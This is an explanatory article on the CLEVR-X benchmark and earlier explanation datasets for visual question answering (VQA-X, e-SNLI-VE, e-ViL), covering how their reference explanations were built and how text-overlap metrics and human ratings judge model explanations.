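# CLEVR-X and Zeynep Akata's work on benchmarks for explanations in visual question answering

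## Explanations written and judged by people

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. For example, a model is given a photograph of a meal and asked "Is this a healthy meal?", and it has to answer "yes" or "no". A natural-language explanation is a sentence the model gives to justify its answer, for example that the plate holds a hot dog with toppings. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) provides 3.6 million explanations, all written by a program, for questions about simple computer-drawn scenes. It was created because of problems with earlier datasets, which had mostly relied on people to write the explanations.

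Zeynep Akata is the last author of CLEVR-X and a co-author of three earlier projects with human-written explanations, VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and e-ViL. According to the page *Zeynep Akata* on the website of her research group, Explainable Machine Learning Munich, she is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Munich and directs the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich. She took up both posts in 2024, after a professorship at the University of Tübingen. VQA-X came mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, where its first author, Dong Huk Park, worked and where Akata was a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and 2017. e-SNLI-VE and e-ViL came mainly from Oxford. Their first authors were Virginie Do and Maxime Kayser, and Akata contributed from Tübingen. CLEVR-X was the only one of the four projects carried out entirely at Tübingen.

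### VQA-X and the PJ-X model

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built VQA-X from an existing collection of photographs with questions and answers. Many of those questions leave little to explain. For example, a person asked why the answer to "What is the color of the banana?" is "yellow" can do little more than point. The team therefore favoured questions that, by existing estimates, someone must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included complementary pairs, in which the same question has different answers for two similar images, so a stock explanation will be wrong for one of them.

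Crowd workers saw the image, the question and the answer, and wrote down the reason for the answer. Park, Hendricks and colleagues wrote in *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, that workers were told to supply a clause that could follow the word "because". One worker explained the answer "yes" to "Can these people arrest someone?" by writing that they are Vancouver police. The finished dataset has 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations, averaging under nine words each. Most training pairs have one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

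Large photo collections already came with captions, but the team needed new sentences because a caption describes the scene in general, whereas an explanation has to pick out the evidence that bears on one question and one answer. For example, a companion dataset on human activities has a picture of a juggler. The picture's caption mentions a man in a black shirt and blue jeans with a glowing ball, though his clothes have nothing to do with juggling. The explanation for "juggling" is that he has two balls in one hand while another is in the air above his other hand.

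Park and colleagues tested the difference between captions and explanations by training one copy of their model on each. Judges compared the output with human-written explanations, without knowing which was which, on questions the model had answered correctly. They rated 45.1% of the sentences from the explanation-trained copy at least as good as the human ones, against 34.5% for the caption-trained copy.

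The model, PJ-X (for "pointing and justification"), works in two stages. In the first, it divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid, combines the features of each cell with a numerical summary of the question, and gives each cell a weight. These weights form an attention map. The model then adds up the cells' features according to their weights and picks one of the 3,000 most common answers. In the second stage, it takes the chosen answer, the image and the question as inputs, computes a new attention map, and writes the explanation one word at a time.

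PJ-X predicts an answer first and then explains it, even when the answer is wrong. In one activity example, it wrongly predicted "vacuuming", and its explanation cited an object that looked a little like a vacuum cleaner.

An explanation can be good because it is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing whatever the model did, or because it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Park and colleagues' 2016 version drew a similar distinction between "introspective" explanations, which reflect a network's decision process, and "justification" explanations, which discuss evidence for the decision as a person would. Their figures showed why the distinction was needed. For a photograph of a skier, the attention map from the answering stage fell on the skis and legs, while the map from the explaining stage fell on other evidence that the written explanation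 mentioned. That explanation could be true of the photograph and still be a poor guide to what had produced the answer "skiing".

Human-written references can only help with plausibility. The crowd workers explained why an answer was right without looking at a model. A system that imitates them perfectly has learned how people justify answers, which may have little to do with how it reaches its own answers.

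### Scoring a sentence against a reference

Nobody can read thousands of generated sentences after every change to a model. Researchers therefore compare each sentence automatically with the reference explanations, the ones stored in the dataset. Most of the usual measures are text-overlap metrics, which come from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning:

- BLEU-4 takes the phrases of one to four words in the model's sentence and measures how many also occur in a reference, with a penalty for very short output.
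- METEOR matches single words, and accepts word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, so that "running" can match "run".
- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, gaps allowed.
- CIDEr compares phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows the weakness of counting shared words. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though only the latter has the same meaning as the reference. The higher-scoring sentence shares two consecutive words with the reference, while the correct paraphrase shares only one.

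Their alternative, BERTScore, uses a language model to turn each word in the two sentences into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, so "imported" can count as a near match for "foreign". It then averages the similarities separately for the reference and the candidate, and combines the two averages into one score.

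That deals with paraphrase, but correct explanations can also cite different facts. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph of a happy girl. Asked why she is happy, one person might write that she has a big smile on her face, and another that her team has just scored a goal. If the dataset contains only the explanation about the smile, a generated explanation that mentions the goal will score badly on any measure of similarity, even one that recognises synonyms well.

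The VQA-X results had already suggested that such scores can differ widely from human opinion. The explanation-trained PJ-X had a BLEU-4 score of 19.8 out of 100, about three times the caption-trained copy's 6.1, while the judges had put the two models about ten percentage points apart. A good part of the BLEU gap was probably due to style, because a model trained on captions writes in the style of captions and shares few phrases with references that follow "because".

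### e-SNLI-VE and the cost of joining datasets

Paying people to write explanations is expensive, so one alternative is to reuse existing ones. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a related task, visual-textual entailment, in which a model sees an image and a sentence, called the hypothesis, and chooses a label. "Entailment" means the image shows that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" means the image shows that it is false, and "neutral" means there is not enough evidence either way.

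The data began as SNLI, a text-only dataset in which people judged a hypothesis against a premise, and the premises were captions of photographs. Other researchers later replaced each caption with its photograph but kept the label. This made some labels wrong, because a photograph shows more than its caption describes. For example, one premise was "A man and woman getting married", and the hypothesis was that they are inside a church. Given only the caption, "neutral" is right. The photograph shows an open-air wedding, which makes the hypothesis false, but the label was still "neutral".

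Do and colleagues checked 150 neutral examples and found that about 31% were mislabelled. When Kayser and colleagues revised the dataset a year later, they checked a new sample of 535 pairs and estimated that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. Three of the researchers independently labelled 100 examples, and all three agreed on only 54. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because people differ on whether a face is sad or a street is crowded.

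The explanations had the same problem, because their writers had been comparing two pieces of text. One SNLI premise describes a man cooking in his apartment with his cat, and the hypothesis is that the man is cooking. The explanation reads "Cooking in his apartment is cooking." This is passable as a comment on the two sentences but useless next to a photograph, since it points to nothing in the picture. After the merger, Kayser and colleagues rated only 42% of the explanations as high quality, meaning correct and relevant. They rated another 22% as correct although a better one was obvious, and 36% as bad.

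To correct the validation and test sets, Do and colleagues had three crowd workers look at each neutral pair again. Each worker chose a label, highlighted the words in the hypothesis that led to that choice, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Every batch of ten pairs included one with a known label, and workers could not submit the batch if they got that one wrong. Only about 62% of the pairs stayed neutral. The error rate in a new sample of 150 pairs was 12%, down from 31% before the correction.

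The training set, with more than half a million pairs, was too large for this, so Kayser and colleagues filtered it by program. Every photograph had five captions, and a language model compared the hypothesis with each of them. If the captions together pointed strongly to entailment or contradiction, the team threw out the "neutral" pair. This lowered the error rate among neutral labels in their sample from 39% to 24%. They also removed:

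- explanations with words such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", a sign that the writer was discussing the wording of a caption;
- pairs whose original caption and hypothesis were nearly identical, which tended to produce explanations that repeat themselves;
- pairs on which the five captions led to conflicting verdicts, which often had poor explanations for contradictions.

About 400,000 training pairs remained. The share of bad explanations in the sample fell from 35.7% to 25.2%, so a model trained on e-SNLI-VE still learned from a bad explanation about one time in four.

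The first models trained on this data, in 2020, did poorly. One predicted a label and then explained it, as PJ-X does. When Do and colleagues read 100 of its explanations for correct predictions, they found 20% relevant. Another wrote the explanation first and passed only that sentence to a separate network, which chose the label. It reached 35% relevance, but its accuracy was about three points lower than that of a model that gave no explanations. The explain-first design also has the advantage that the sentence determines the label. It is still only partly faithful, because nothing shows how the first network arrived at the sentence. Do and colleagues noted that relevance meant giving good reasons for the correct label, and they left the question of how the model works internally for future work.

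### e-ViL and its human judges

By 2021 each research group was running its own human evaluation with different questions and formulas, so nobody could compare the results. Kayser and colleagues built e-ViL as a common test. It covers the datasets VQA-X, the revised e-SNLI-VE, and VCR, whose questions about film stills require guesses about people's motives and circumstances. The team tested three existing models (PJ-X, FME and RVT) on all three datasets, along with their own new model, e-UG, which feeds a joint representation of image and text into the language model GPT-2.

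Judges first answered the question themselves, and the team discarded their ratings if they got it wrong. They then read two explanations, one generated and one from the dataset, without knowing which was which. They rated whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes" (scored as 1), "weak yes" (two thirds), "weak no" (one third) or "no" (0). Three people rated each item, and the sample for each model and dataset was about 300 questions that the model had answered correctly.

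A model could look good under this scheme by explaining a few easy cases well and getting the rest wrong. The team therefore added an overall score:

overall score = answer accuracy × explanation score

The overall score multiplies the explanation score by the share of questions answered correctly, which is the same as giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. This can change how models rank. On VQA-X, RVT had better explanations than FME (67.1 against 63.2 out of 100) but answered fewer questions correctly (68.6% against 75.5%), so its overall score of 46.0 fell below FME's 47.7. Kayser and colleagues acknowledged that the rule is a simplification. An explanation of a wrong answer might still be useful because it shows a user where the model went wrong.

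e-UG came first on all three datasets, with an average explanation score of 68.5. These were small models by later standards and their scores are history. The ratings of the human-written references have aged less, because they concern the data. Judges gave a plain "yes" to 66.3% of the VQA-X references and to 55.1% of those in e-SNLI-VE. For VCR the figure was 51.3%. If "weak yes" counts as well, the shares rise to 91.4%, 82.8% and 87.9%, so most references were acceptable to most judges. Even so, about one rating in six of an e-SNLI-VE reference was a "no" or "weak no", and an automatic metric treats that reference as a model answer like any other.

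The team also computed the rank correlation between each of ten metrics and the human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the explanations in the same order, and 0 means no relation. No metric's correlation exceeded 0.293 across the three datasets combined.

| Metric | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
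| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| CIDEr | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.245 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |

METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.438 on VQA-X, high enough to make it some guide to explanation quality. On VCR it was only 0.113, and the correlations for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L were close to zero. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so a wider range of answers can be right. BERTScore can handle synonyms but was barely ahead of METEOR, which fits the case of the happy girl in suggesting that different wording is only part of the problem.

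The weak agreement between automatic scores and human ratings on single sentences did not average out in comparisons of whole systems on VCR. The combined automatic score put FME well ahead of e-UG, but the human judges preferred e-UG.

In the same paper, the team also trained a version of GPT-2 that received the question and the answer but no image. On VQA-X, its explanations had a BERTScore of 85.3, slightly above PJ-X (84.6) and FME (85.2), which both use the image. One reason is that many VQA-X explanations are easy to guess. If the question is what the woman is doing and the answer is "surfing", a sentence about riding a wave on a surfboard will usually be close to the reference explanation. The judges did not rate this model's explanations, so it is hard to know how much of its score came from guessable references and how much from a lenient metric.

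Kayser and colleagues also did not measure faithfulness, which they named as a question for future work. The judges saw an image, a question, an answer and a sentence explaining the answer.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a language model that can read images score explanations of image classifications on nine criteria. On six of them, its scores correlated with those of human raters at above 0.60. This is much higher than the figures from 2021, though they are not directly comparable because the task is different. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reported moderate agreement between two automatic quality scores and human experts. But Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that multimodal judges accept more wrong answers when these come with a plausible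 explanation.

None of this was available when Leonard Salewski, who had also worked on e-ViL, and his co-authors designed CLEVR-X. Existing metrics tracked human opinion weakly, and the reference explanations were too uneven to show what a low score meant. Salewski and colleagues complained that some VQA-X explanations merely describe the image, that others depend on outside knowledge, such as what cars looked like in the 1950s, and that many in e-SNLI-VE amount to "x because x". They therefore used no human-written references in CLEVR-X.

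## How CLEVR-X builds its explanations

Salewski and colleagues showed what they wanted from an explanation by putting a CLEVR-X example next to the VQA-X one with the 1950s cars and a circular one from e-SNLI-VE. In the CLEVR-X example, the statement "There is a purple metallic ball" is followed by the question "what number of cyan objects are right of it?" The answer is 1, and the explanation, which anyone can check against the picture, is that a cyan cylinder is on the ball's right side.

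The difference matters when a model does badly, because a poor score on the 1950s question could come from weak vision, ignorance about cars, or a sensible explanation that the crowd worker didn't write. The question about the ball requires no outside knowledge, and a program can list many of the acceptable explanations in advance because the pictures come from an older dataset, CLEVR, which includes a full record of each picture's contents.

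### The scenes and questions of CLEVR

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2017) built *CLEVR* to test whether VQA models reason about images or exploit regularities in the data. For example, a model can answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" without using the image if people mostly ask that question about snowy pictures. The name is pronounced "clever", after Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

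A program makes each picture by choosing a random scene of three to ten objects, which the graphics software Blender then draws. Every object has four properties:

- shape (cube, sphere or cylinder);
- size (large or small);
- material (shiny metal or matte rubber);
- colour (one of eight).

This allows 96 kinds of object. No two objects intersect, and each is at least partly visible.

The record of the scene is a scene graph, a machine-readable list of the objects, their properties and their spatial relations. The direction "behind" is the camera's line of sight projected onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. "Left", "right" and "in front" work in a similar way. Johnson and colleagues chose this fixed rule because the everyday meaning of such words also depends on viewpoint and context, which they found hard to reproduce.

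Each question comes with a functional program, a chain of simple operations such as filtering objects by colour or counting them. Running the program on the scene graph gives the answer. Each of the 90 question families has one program template with blanks to fill in and about four English phrasings. The question generator rejects a question such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes are right of the sphere, because the question then has no single answer. It also rejects the question if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere is then not needed to identify it. The generator also evens out how often each answer appears within a family, so that a model gains little by guessing the most common one.

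The families fall into nine question types, which Salewski and colleagues later used to break down their results:

- Zero-hop, one-hop, two-hop and three-hop questions differ in how many relations one has to follow. "What color is the cube to the left of the ball?" takes one hop.
- Same-relate questions pick out an object by a property it shares with another, for example by asking for the colour of whichever cube matches the ball in size.
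- Comparison questions ask whether two objects have the same property.
- Compare-integer questions compare two counts, as in "Are there more cubes than red balls?"
- Single-and questions ask about objects that meet two conditions, and single-or questions about objects that meet either of two.

The 28 possible answers are yes, no, the numbers from 0 to 10, and the names of properties such as "red" and "rubber". The question about the purple ball takes one hop, and its answer is a number.

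### From program to sentence

CLEVR's creators ran each program to get the answer. Salewski and colleagues run it again and keep a trace, a record of what each intermediate step returns. The table below follows the purple-ball question through a scene with five objects. The purple ball and the cyan cylinder come from the published example. The other three objects, a red cube to the right of the ball and a cyan cube and a grey ball to its left, are invented for illustration.

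| Operation | Result | Goes into the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | All five objects | No |
| Filter for purple, metal and sphere | Purple ball | Yes |
| Check that exactly one object remains | Purple ball | No |
| Find everything to the right of it | Cyan cylinder, red cube | Yes |
| Filter for cyan | Cyan cylinder | Yes |
| Count | 1 | No, this is the answer |

The trace leaves out the grey ball and the cyan cube because no recorded operation returns them. It includes the red cube, but the next step removes it. When an operation only narrows the previous one's result, the explanation mentions only the narrower result. Otherwise, the explanation for a question about large objects of a certain colour would list a small cube and a large cube, then add that only the second is large.

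Each remaining object still has four properties, and naming them all would make the sentences long. The generator therefore keeps the properties mentioned in the question, so that a reader can recognise the same object in both places. It always keeps the shape, because "cylinder" can serve as the noun where the question has only "object". It also includes any property the question asks for, such as a colour. If the cylinder in the example is small and made of rubber, the generator shortens its description to "cyan cylinder", because neither its size nor its material bears on the question. It also omits the ball's size, leaving "purple metallic ball".

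Next, the generator inserts these descriptions into the blanks of a template sentence. Each question type has one or more templates. In the example, the result begins "There is a cyan cylinder" and continues "which is on the right side of the purple metallic ball". The template changes "right of" to "on the right side of", but the description of the ball matches the question word for word.

The generator varies the wording so that a question is not limited to one rigid explanation. It picks synonyms at random for properties that the question did not name. Given "Is there a small object?", it may call a cube a "box", but it will not replace "small" with "tiny", even though CLEVR treats the two words as equivalent. It also shuffles the order of listed objects. If the invented cyan cube were also to the right of the ball, some versions would mention the cylinder first and others the cube. The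 generator merges repeated descriptions into a number, as in "two cyan cylinders". If no object matches, it states that there is none.

The generator samples up to ten different sentences per question from the resulting variants. Most questions get fewer, presumably because a short sentence about one object can vary in only a few ways.

### Size and division of the dataset

CLEVR-X has an average of 4.29 explanations per question. Its three parts are as follows.

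| Part | Images | Questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 56,000 | 559,969 | 2,401,275 |
| Validation | 14,000 | 139,995 | 599,711 |
| Test | 15,000 | 149,984 | 644,151 |
| Total | 85,000 | 849,948 | 3,645,137 |

CLEVR-X leaves out the 15,000 test images among CLEVR's 100,000. Salewski and colleagues could not use them because tracing requires scene graphs and functional programs, which the download page for *CLEVR* (2017) offers only for the training and validation images. They therefore turned the original validation set into the CLEVR-X test set. For a new validation set, they took a fifth of the original training images, along with all the questions about them, so that no image appears in both the training and validation sets. They also skipped 29 questions with malformed programs.

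The project page by Salewski and colleagues lists 70,000 training images, which is the size of CLEVR's training set before the team removed a fifth of it. The correct figure is almost certainly 56,000, because the page and the paper give the same number of training explanations. The page also lists 10 explanations for each sample, but 10 is the maximum.

The explanations are 7 to 53 words long and average 21.53 words. Longer questions get longer explanations (the correlation is 0.89) because each explanation has to account for every component of the question. The 3.6 million explanations use only 96 different words. VQA-X has about 1/87 as many explanations but uses 10,315 different words, though misspellings inflate that count.

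### Checking the sentences with people

An explanation generated by a program can be true but too hard to follow. "There is a blue sphere" is easy to understand, but many CLEVR-X explanations locate an object relative to a second object, and the second relative to a third. Salewski and colleagues therefore ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They drew 900 samples to test completeness and another 900 to test relevance, with 100 from each question type in each set. Three workers judged each sample, and 134 people took part.

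Workers saw an image and a question, and had to answer the question correctly before choosing between two explanations, one of which was the original from CLEVR-X. In the completeness test, the other explanation lacked at least one necessary object. The team had removed the object from the trace and generated the sentence again, so workers could not identify the incomplete explanation by its grammar. In the relevance test, the other explanation came from a different sample in the same question family and did not match the image.

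| Question type | Completeness (% correct) | Relevance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-hop | 100.00 | 99.67 |
| One-hop | 98.00 | 99.00 |
| Two-hop | 98.67 | 95.67 |
| Three-hop | 94.00 | 89.00 |
| Same-relate | 100.00 | 95.67 |
| Comparison | 83.67 | 87.33 |
| Compare-integer | 77.00 | 83.67 |
| Single-or | 84.00 | 90.67 |
| Single-and | 94.33 | 92.00 |
| All | 92.19 | 92.52 |

People can read these sentences, and they usually notice when an object is missing. The results are weakest for the compare-integer type, where accuracy was 77%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so if workers guessed whenever they could not tell the difference, they could tell in only about 54% of these cases.

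Part of the difficulty is that people find these questions hard anyway. When Johnson and colleagues had workers answer 5,500 CLEVR questions, the majority vote of three people was right 92.6% of the time overall, but only 79% when the question was whether two counts were equal. The missing object may also be easy to overlook. Suppose a scene has four cubes and one red ball, and the question is whether there are more cubes than red balls. An explanation that mentions only three of the cubes still supports the answer "yes", so a worker has to check it against the picture to notice that a cube is missing. But this cannot be the only reason, because workers also did fairly badly on comparison questions, where leaving out one of the two objects should be more obvious.

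Some workers got every compare-integer or single-or item wrong, but this is probably weak evidence about the sentences. The completeness test collected 2,700 judgments from 78 workers, or about four per worker for each question type, so a score of zero could come from one or two choices.

Salewski and colleagues noted that a worker could pass the relevance test by spotting a single object in the wrong explanation that did not belong. The test therefore shows that people can match an explanation to its image. It doesn't measure whether the explanations contain unnecessary details, since both options came from the same generator and had the same style.

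The workers in the study judged reference explanations for correct answers and saw no model output, so the results cannot show whether such explanations help people understand a VQA system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) later examined that question with data from CLEVR-X.

### What "correct by construction" guarantees

Salewski and colleagues describe the explanations as correct by construction. The picture and the explanation come from the same scene graph, so a CLEVR-X reference cannot mention an object that is not there or give the wrong colour unless the generator has a bug. Human-written references lack this guarantee, as the error rates in e-SNLI-VE showed. For spatial relations, though, "correct" means correct under CLEVR's geometric rule. An object far behind the ball and very slightly to the right counts as "right of" it, even if a person would just call it "behind".

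The explanations are also meant to be complete, which Salewski and colleagues define as containing everything one needs to answer the question without seeing the image. The explanation in the example mentions one cyan cylinder to the right of the ball but does not rule out a second cyan object there, so a reader can infer the answer "1" only by assuming that the explanation lists every match. This is a small gap, because the assumption always holds in CLEVR-X and people routinely make it in conversation.

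A bigger limitation is that the trace follows only one route to the answer. Johnson and colleagues found that many CLEVR questions have a shortcut. One question identifies a large object through a chain of three others and asks for its shape. In that scene, every large object to the left of any cylinder is also a cylinder, so a model can answer correctly without finding the right object. Likewise, if the cyan cylinder were the only cyan thing in the picture, a model could ignore the ball, count the cyan objects, and still answer "1". The reference explanation would still mention the ball because it follows the steps of the question's program, which may differ from the model's.

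This control limits CLEVR to a few kinds of object. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's rules might do well on it and fail on real images, and they advised using it alongside other datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) adds that models can overfit to so few kinds of object. Johnson and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in a variant of CLEVR where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four. When they trained models on it and then swapped the colours, the best model's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. CLEVR-X uses ordinary CLEVR, without the swap, so it does not test whether a model can explain unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. Salewski and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to the variant, which also has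 scene graphs.

The wording is just as narrow. Salewski and colleagues argue that the small vocabulary and lack of spelling errors are an advantage, because text-overlap metrics then capture whether an explanation is correct and complete. This seems too optimistic, because sentences from the same template share most of their words whether or not they are true. If a model wrote "left" instead of "right" in its explanation about the purple ball, the sentence would be false, but fifteen of its sixteen words would still match the reference.

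## What models scored on CLEVR-X

Salewski and colleagues trained two existing models on CLEVR-X and compared their explanations with the reference explanations. The first, PJ-X, chooses an answer and then explains it. Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney published the second, the Faithful Multimodal model (FM), in 2019, and it appeared in e-ViL as FME.

FM adds an explanation module to an older VQA model called Up-Down. Training pushes the explanation to agree with the predicted answer and with the image regions that the answering stage weighted most heavily. The "faithful" in its name means faithful to the image, so an explanation should mention things that are there. This differs from reflecting how the model reached its answer, though using the answering stage's attention does connect the explanation to that stage.

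The team also scored two baselines that use neither the image nor the question. The random-words baseline combines random words from the dataset's vocabulary. The random-explanations baseline copies an answer and its explanation from a random training example, so the explanation is well formed but usually describes a different scene.

Since no correct explanation can justify a wrong answer, the team scored PJ-X and FM only on the questions each answered correctly. They scored the baselines on the whole test set.

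| Model | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.0 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Random explanations | 10.9 | 16.6 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 3.6 |
| FM | 78.8 | 52.5 | 85.8 | 566.8 | 80.3 |
| PJ-X | 87.4 | 58.9 | 93.4 | 639.8 | 63.0 |

The baselines' accuracy of 3.6% is what random guessing among 28 answers would give. CIDEr scores can go far above 100, and a perfect match has no fixed score. Two PJ-X explanations that scored 100 on the other three metrics had CIDEr scores of 744.0 and 462.4.

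Neither PJ-X nor FM was among the best models at answering CLEVR questions. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues had reached 68.5% with their best model and 51.4% with a version of the pre-CLEVR network that PJ-X uses to choose answers. Architectures designed for multi-step reasoning then made large gains on CLEVR, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text. PJ-X and FM are not among those architectures, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

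### Why the scores are so high

PJ-X scored 58.9 on METEOR for CLEVR-X and 19.7 for VQA-X. Its CIDEr score on CLEVR-X was nearly eight times its 82.7 on VQA-X. The higher scores don't mean that PJ-X explained CLEVR scenes better than photographs. Salewski and colleagues attribute the difference to CLEVR-X's small vocabulary and longer sentences, which make it easier for phrases to match. The shared templates probably help too. CLEVR-X also has more references per question than VQA-X or e-SNLI-VE, so a generated sentence has more chances to match one.

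The random-explanations baseline gives an idea of how high a score can be without describing the right scene. Its ROUGE-L on CLEVR-X was 35.3, although its sentences were about other scenes. On e-SNLI-VE, FM and PJ-X reached only 29.9 and 28.6 after training. In *ILLUME*, a later project that used CLEVR-X, Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) warn against comparing scores across datasets because the number of references, the vocabulary and the sentence length differ.

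### Whether PJ-X explained better than FM

PJ-X beat FM on all four explanation metrics, and Salewski and colleagues call its performance significantly stronger. But each model's score covers only the test questions it answered correctly, about 94,000 for PJ-X and 120,000 for FM. If FM's roughly 26,000 additional questions were harder, they would have lowered its score.

On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, FM had the higher explanation scores and PJ-X the higher accuracy. So on all three datasets, including CLEVR-X, the less accurate model had the higher explanation scores. With only two models, this could be a coincidence.

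The overall score from e-ViL, which multiplies the explanation score by accuracy, puts the models on a more equal footing because it covers the whole test set. Salewski's team did not report it, but one can estimate it from their results:

| Metric × accuracy | PJ-X | FM |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| METEOR | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.8 | 68.9 |
| CIDEr | 403 | 455 |

These figures are approximate because a metric such as BLEU-4 pools its matches over the whole test set instead of averaging over sentences. Still, the order reverses on every metric by a fair margin. The team had used a similar rule earlier to choose which trained version of each model to keep. They replaced the explanations of wrong answers with empty text and then averaged the four metrics.

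Answering more questions correctly raises FM's overall score, so that score doesn't show which model writes better explanations. Suppose FM correctly answered every question that PJ-X did and explained those answers equally well. Its METEOR average would then fall to 52.5 only if it scored about 29 on the other questions it got right. That would be very low for a trained model on this dataset, so PJ-X's explanations probably followed the references more closely. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered correctly would give a firmer result. A user would still have been better off with FM, because PJ-X got more than a third of the answers wrong.

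### Results by type of answer

Every CLEVR question has a known type, so the team could break down PJ-X's results. Its METEOR score was 63.3 when the answer was an attribute such as a colour or a material, 57.3 when it was a number, and 55.6 when it was "yes" or "no". Longer chains of relations made the explanations slightly worse: the score was 64.9 for zero-hop questions and 62.1 for three-hop questions. Single-or questions were harder to explain than single-and questions.

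Explanations of yes/no answers scored lower than explanations for counting problems, as Salewski and colleagues note in their results section. In their conclusion, they mistakenly write that explanations for counting problems are worse than for other answer types, and they call for more research on counting.

Counting may still partly explain the low yes/no score, because compare-integer questions have yes/no answers but require two counts. Guessing could also contribute, since a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be right about half the time, whereas a guess at one of eight colours will usually be wrong. PJ-X's correct yes/no answers therefore probably include more cases where it had not found the right objects, and its explanations in those cases would tend to be wrong too. The team didn't test either idea.

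### How many references a metric needs

To see how much the number of references affects a score, the team scored PJ-X's explanations against at most one reference per question, chosen at random, then against at most two, and so on up to ten. They reported each result as a percentage of the score with all references.

BLEU-4 needed nearly three references per question to reach 95% of its final value. A single synonym in the middle of a phrase is enough to break a BLEU-4 match. CIDEr reached 95.7% with one reference, and METEOR and ROUGE-L fell in between. Salewski and colleagues suggest that CIDEr needs fewer references because its weighting favours words for colours and shapes.

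They concluded that BLEU-4 may be unreliable on e-SNLI-VE, which has one reference per test example. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment probably understates the problem for human-written datasets. All the references for a CLEVR-X question state the same facts in slightly different words, whereas human explanations can cite different facts, as with the happy girl.

A score that settles quickly may also not be a good guide to quality. In e-ViL, CIDEr matched human ratings less closely than METEOR did.

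### Whether a high score means a true explanation

One example from Salewski and colleagues counts against their claim that text-overlap metrics capture correctness on CLEVR-X. For the question "Are there any small matte cubes?", PJ-X answered "yes" with the explanation "There is a small matte cube." The correct answer is "no", and the reference explanation is "There are no small matte cubes."

The two sentences contradict each other, but the METEOR score was 76.9. That is well above PJ-X's 58.9 on the questions it answered correctly, although a score for one short sentence is not strictly comparable with one for the whole test set. METEOR counts "cube" as a match for "cubes", and the missing "no" lowers the score only slightly. ROUGE-L was 57.1. BLEU-4 was 0.0 because the sentences share no four-word phrase, but a true explanation that is worded differently can also score zero for this reason.

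This example did not affect PJ-X's published score, because the team left out explanations of wrong answers. But a false explanation still counted if the answer was right. A model could correctly answer "1" to the purple-ball question, write "left" instead of "right" in its explanation, and still have that explanation scored. The team did not report how often PJ-X or FM made such mistakes, so a METEOR score of 58.9 could come from mostly true sentences in varied wording, or from many perfect sentences mixed with false ones.

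BERTScore does not solve the problem either. For *The Illusion of Competence*, researchers at Bielefeld University trained two newer models on CLEVR-X, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, which write the answer and the explanation together as one sentence. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly when it saw the image in colour but incorrectly when the image was in greyscale. NLX-GPT's explanations had an average BERTScore of 0.76 for the colour images and 0.74 for the greyscale ones, and Uni-NLX's averaged 0.75 and 0.74. The scores therefore hardly differed between explanations of right and wrong answers. On the CLEVR-X questions, BERTScore also had no significant correlation with any of the human ratings that the team collected. The sample was small, with 32 CLEVR-X items per model.

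### ILLUME

Brack and colleagues trained MAGMA, a general-purpose model that adds image input to a large language model, on the reference explanations from the whole CLEVR-X training set. It reached 95.0 on BLEU-4, 68.0 on METEOR and 96.9 on ROUGE-L, all higher than PJ-X's scores. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers gave MAGMA the correct answer along with each question, while PJ-X had to predict it. For the same reason, there is no answer accuracy for MAGMA in this test.

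MAGMA's CIDEr score was 273.4, less than half of PJ-X's 639.8, and Brack's team did not explain the gap. MAGMA's sentences are unlikely to have been worse, since its other three scores were higher than PJ-X's. CIDEr's word weights depend on the set of reference texts used, so the two teams may have calculated the score differently.

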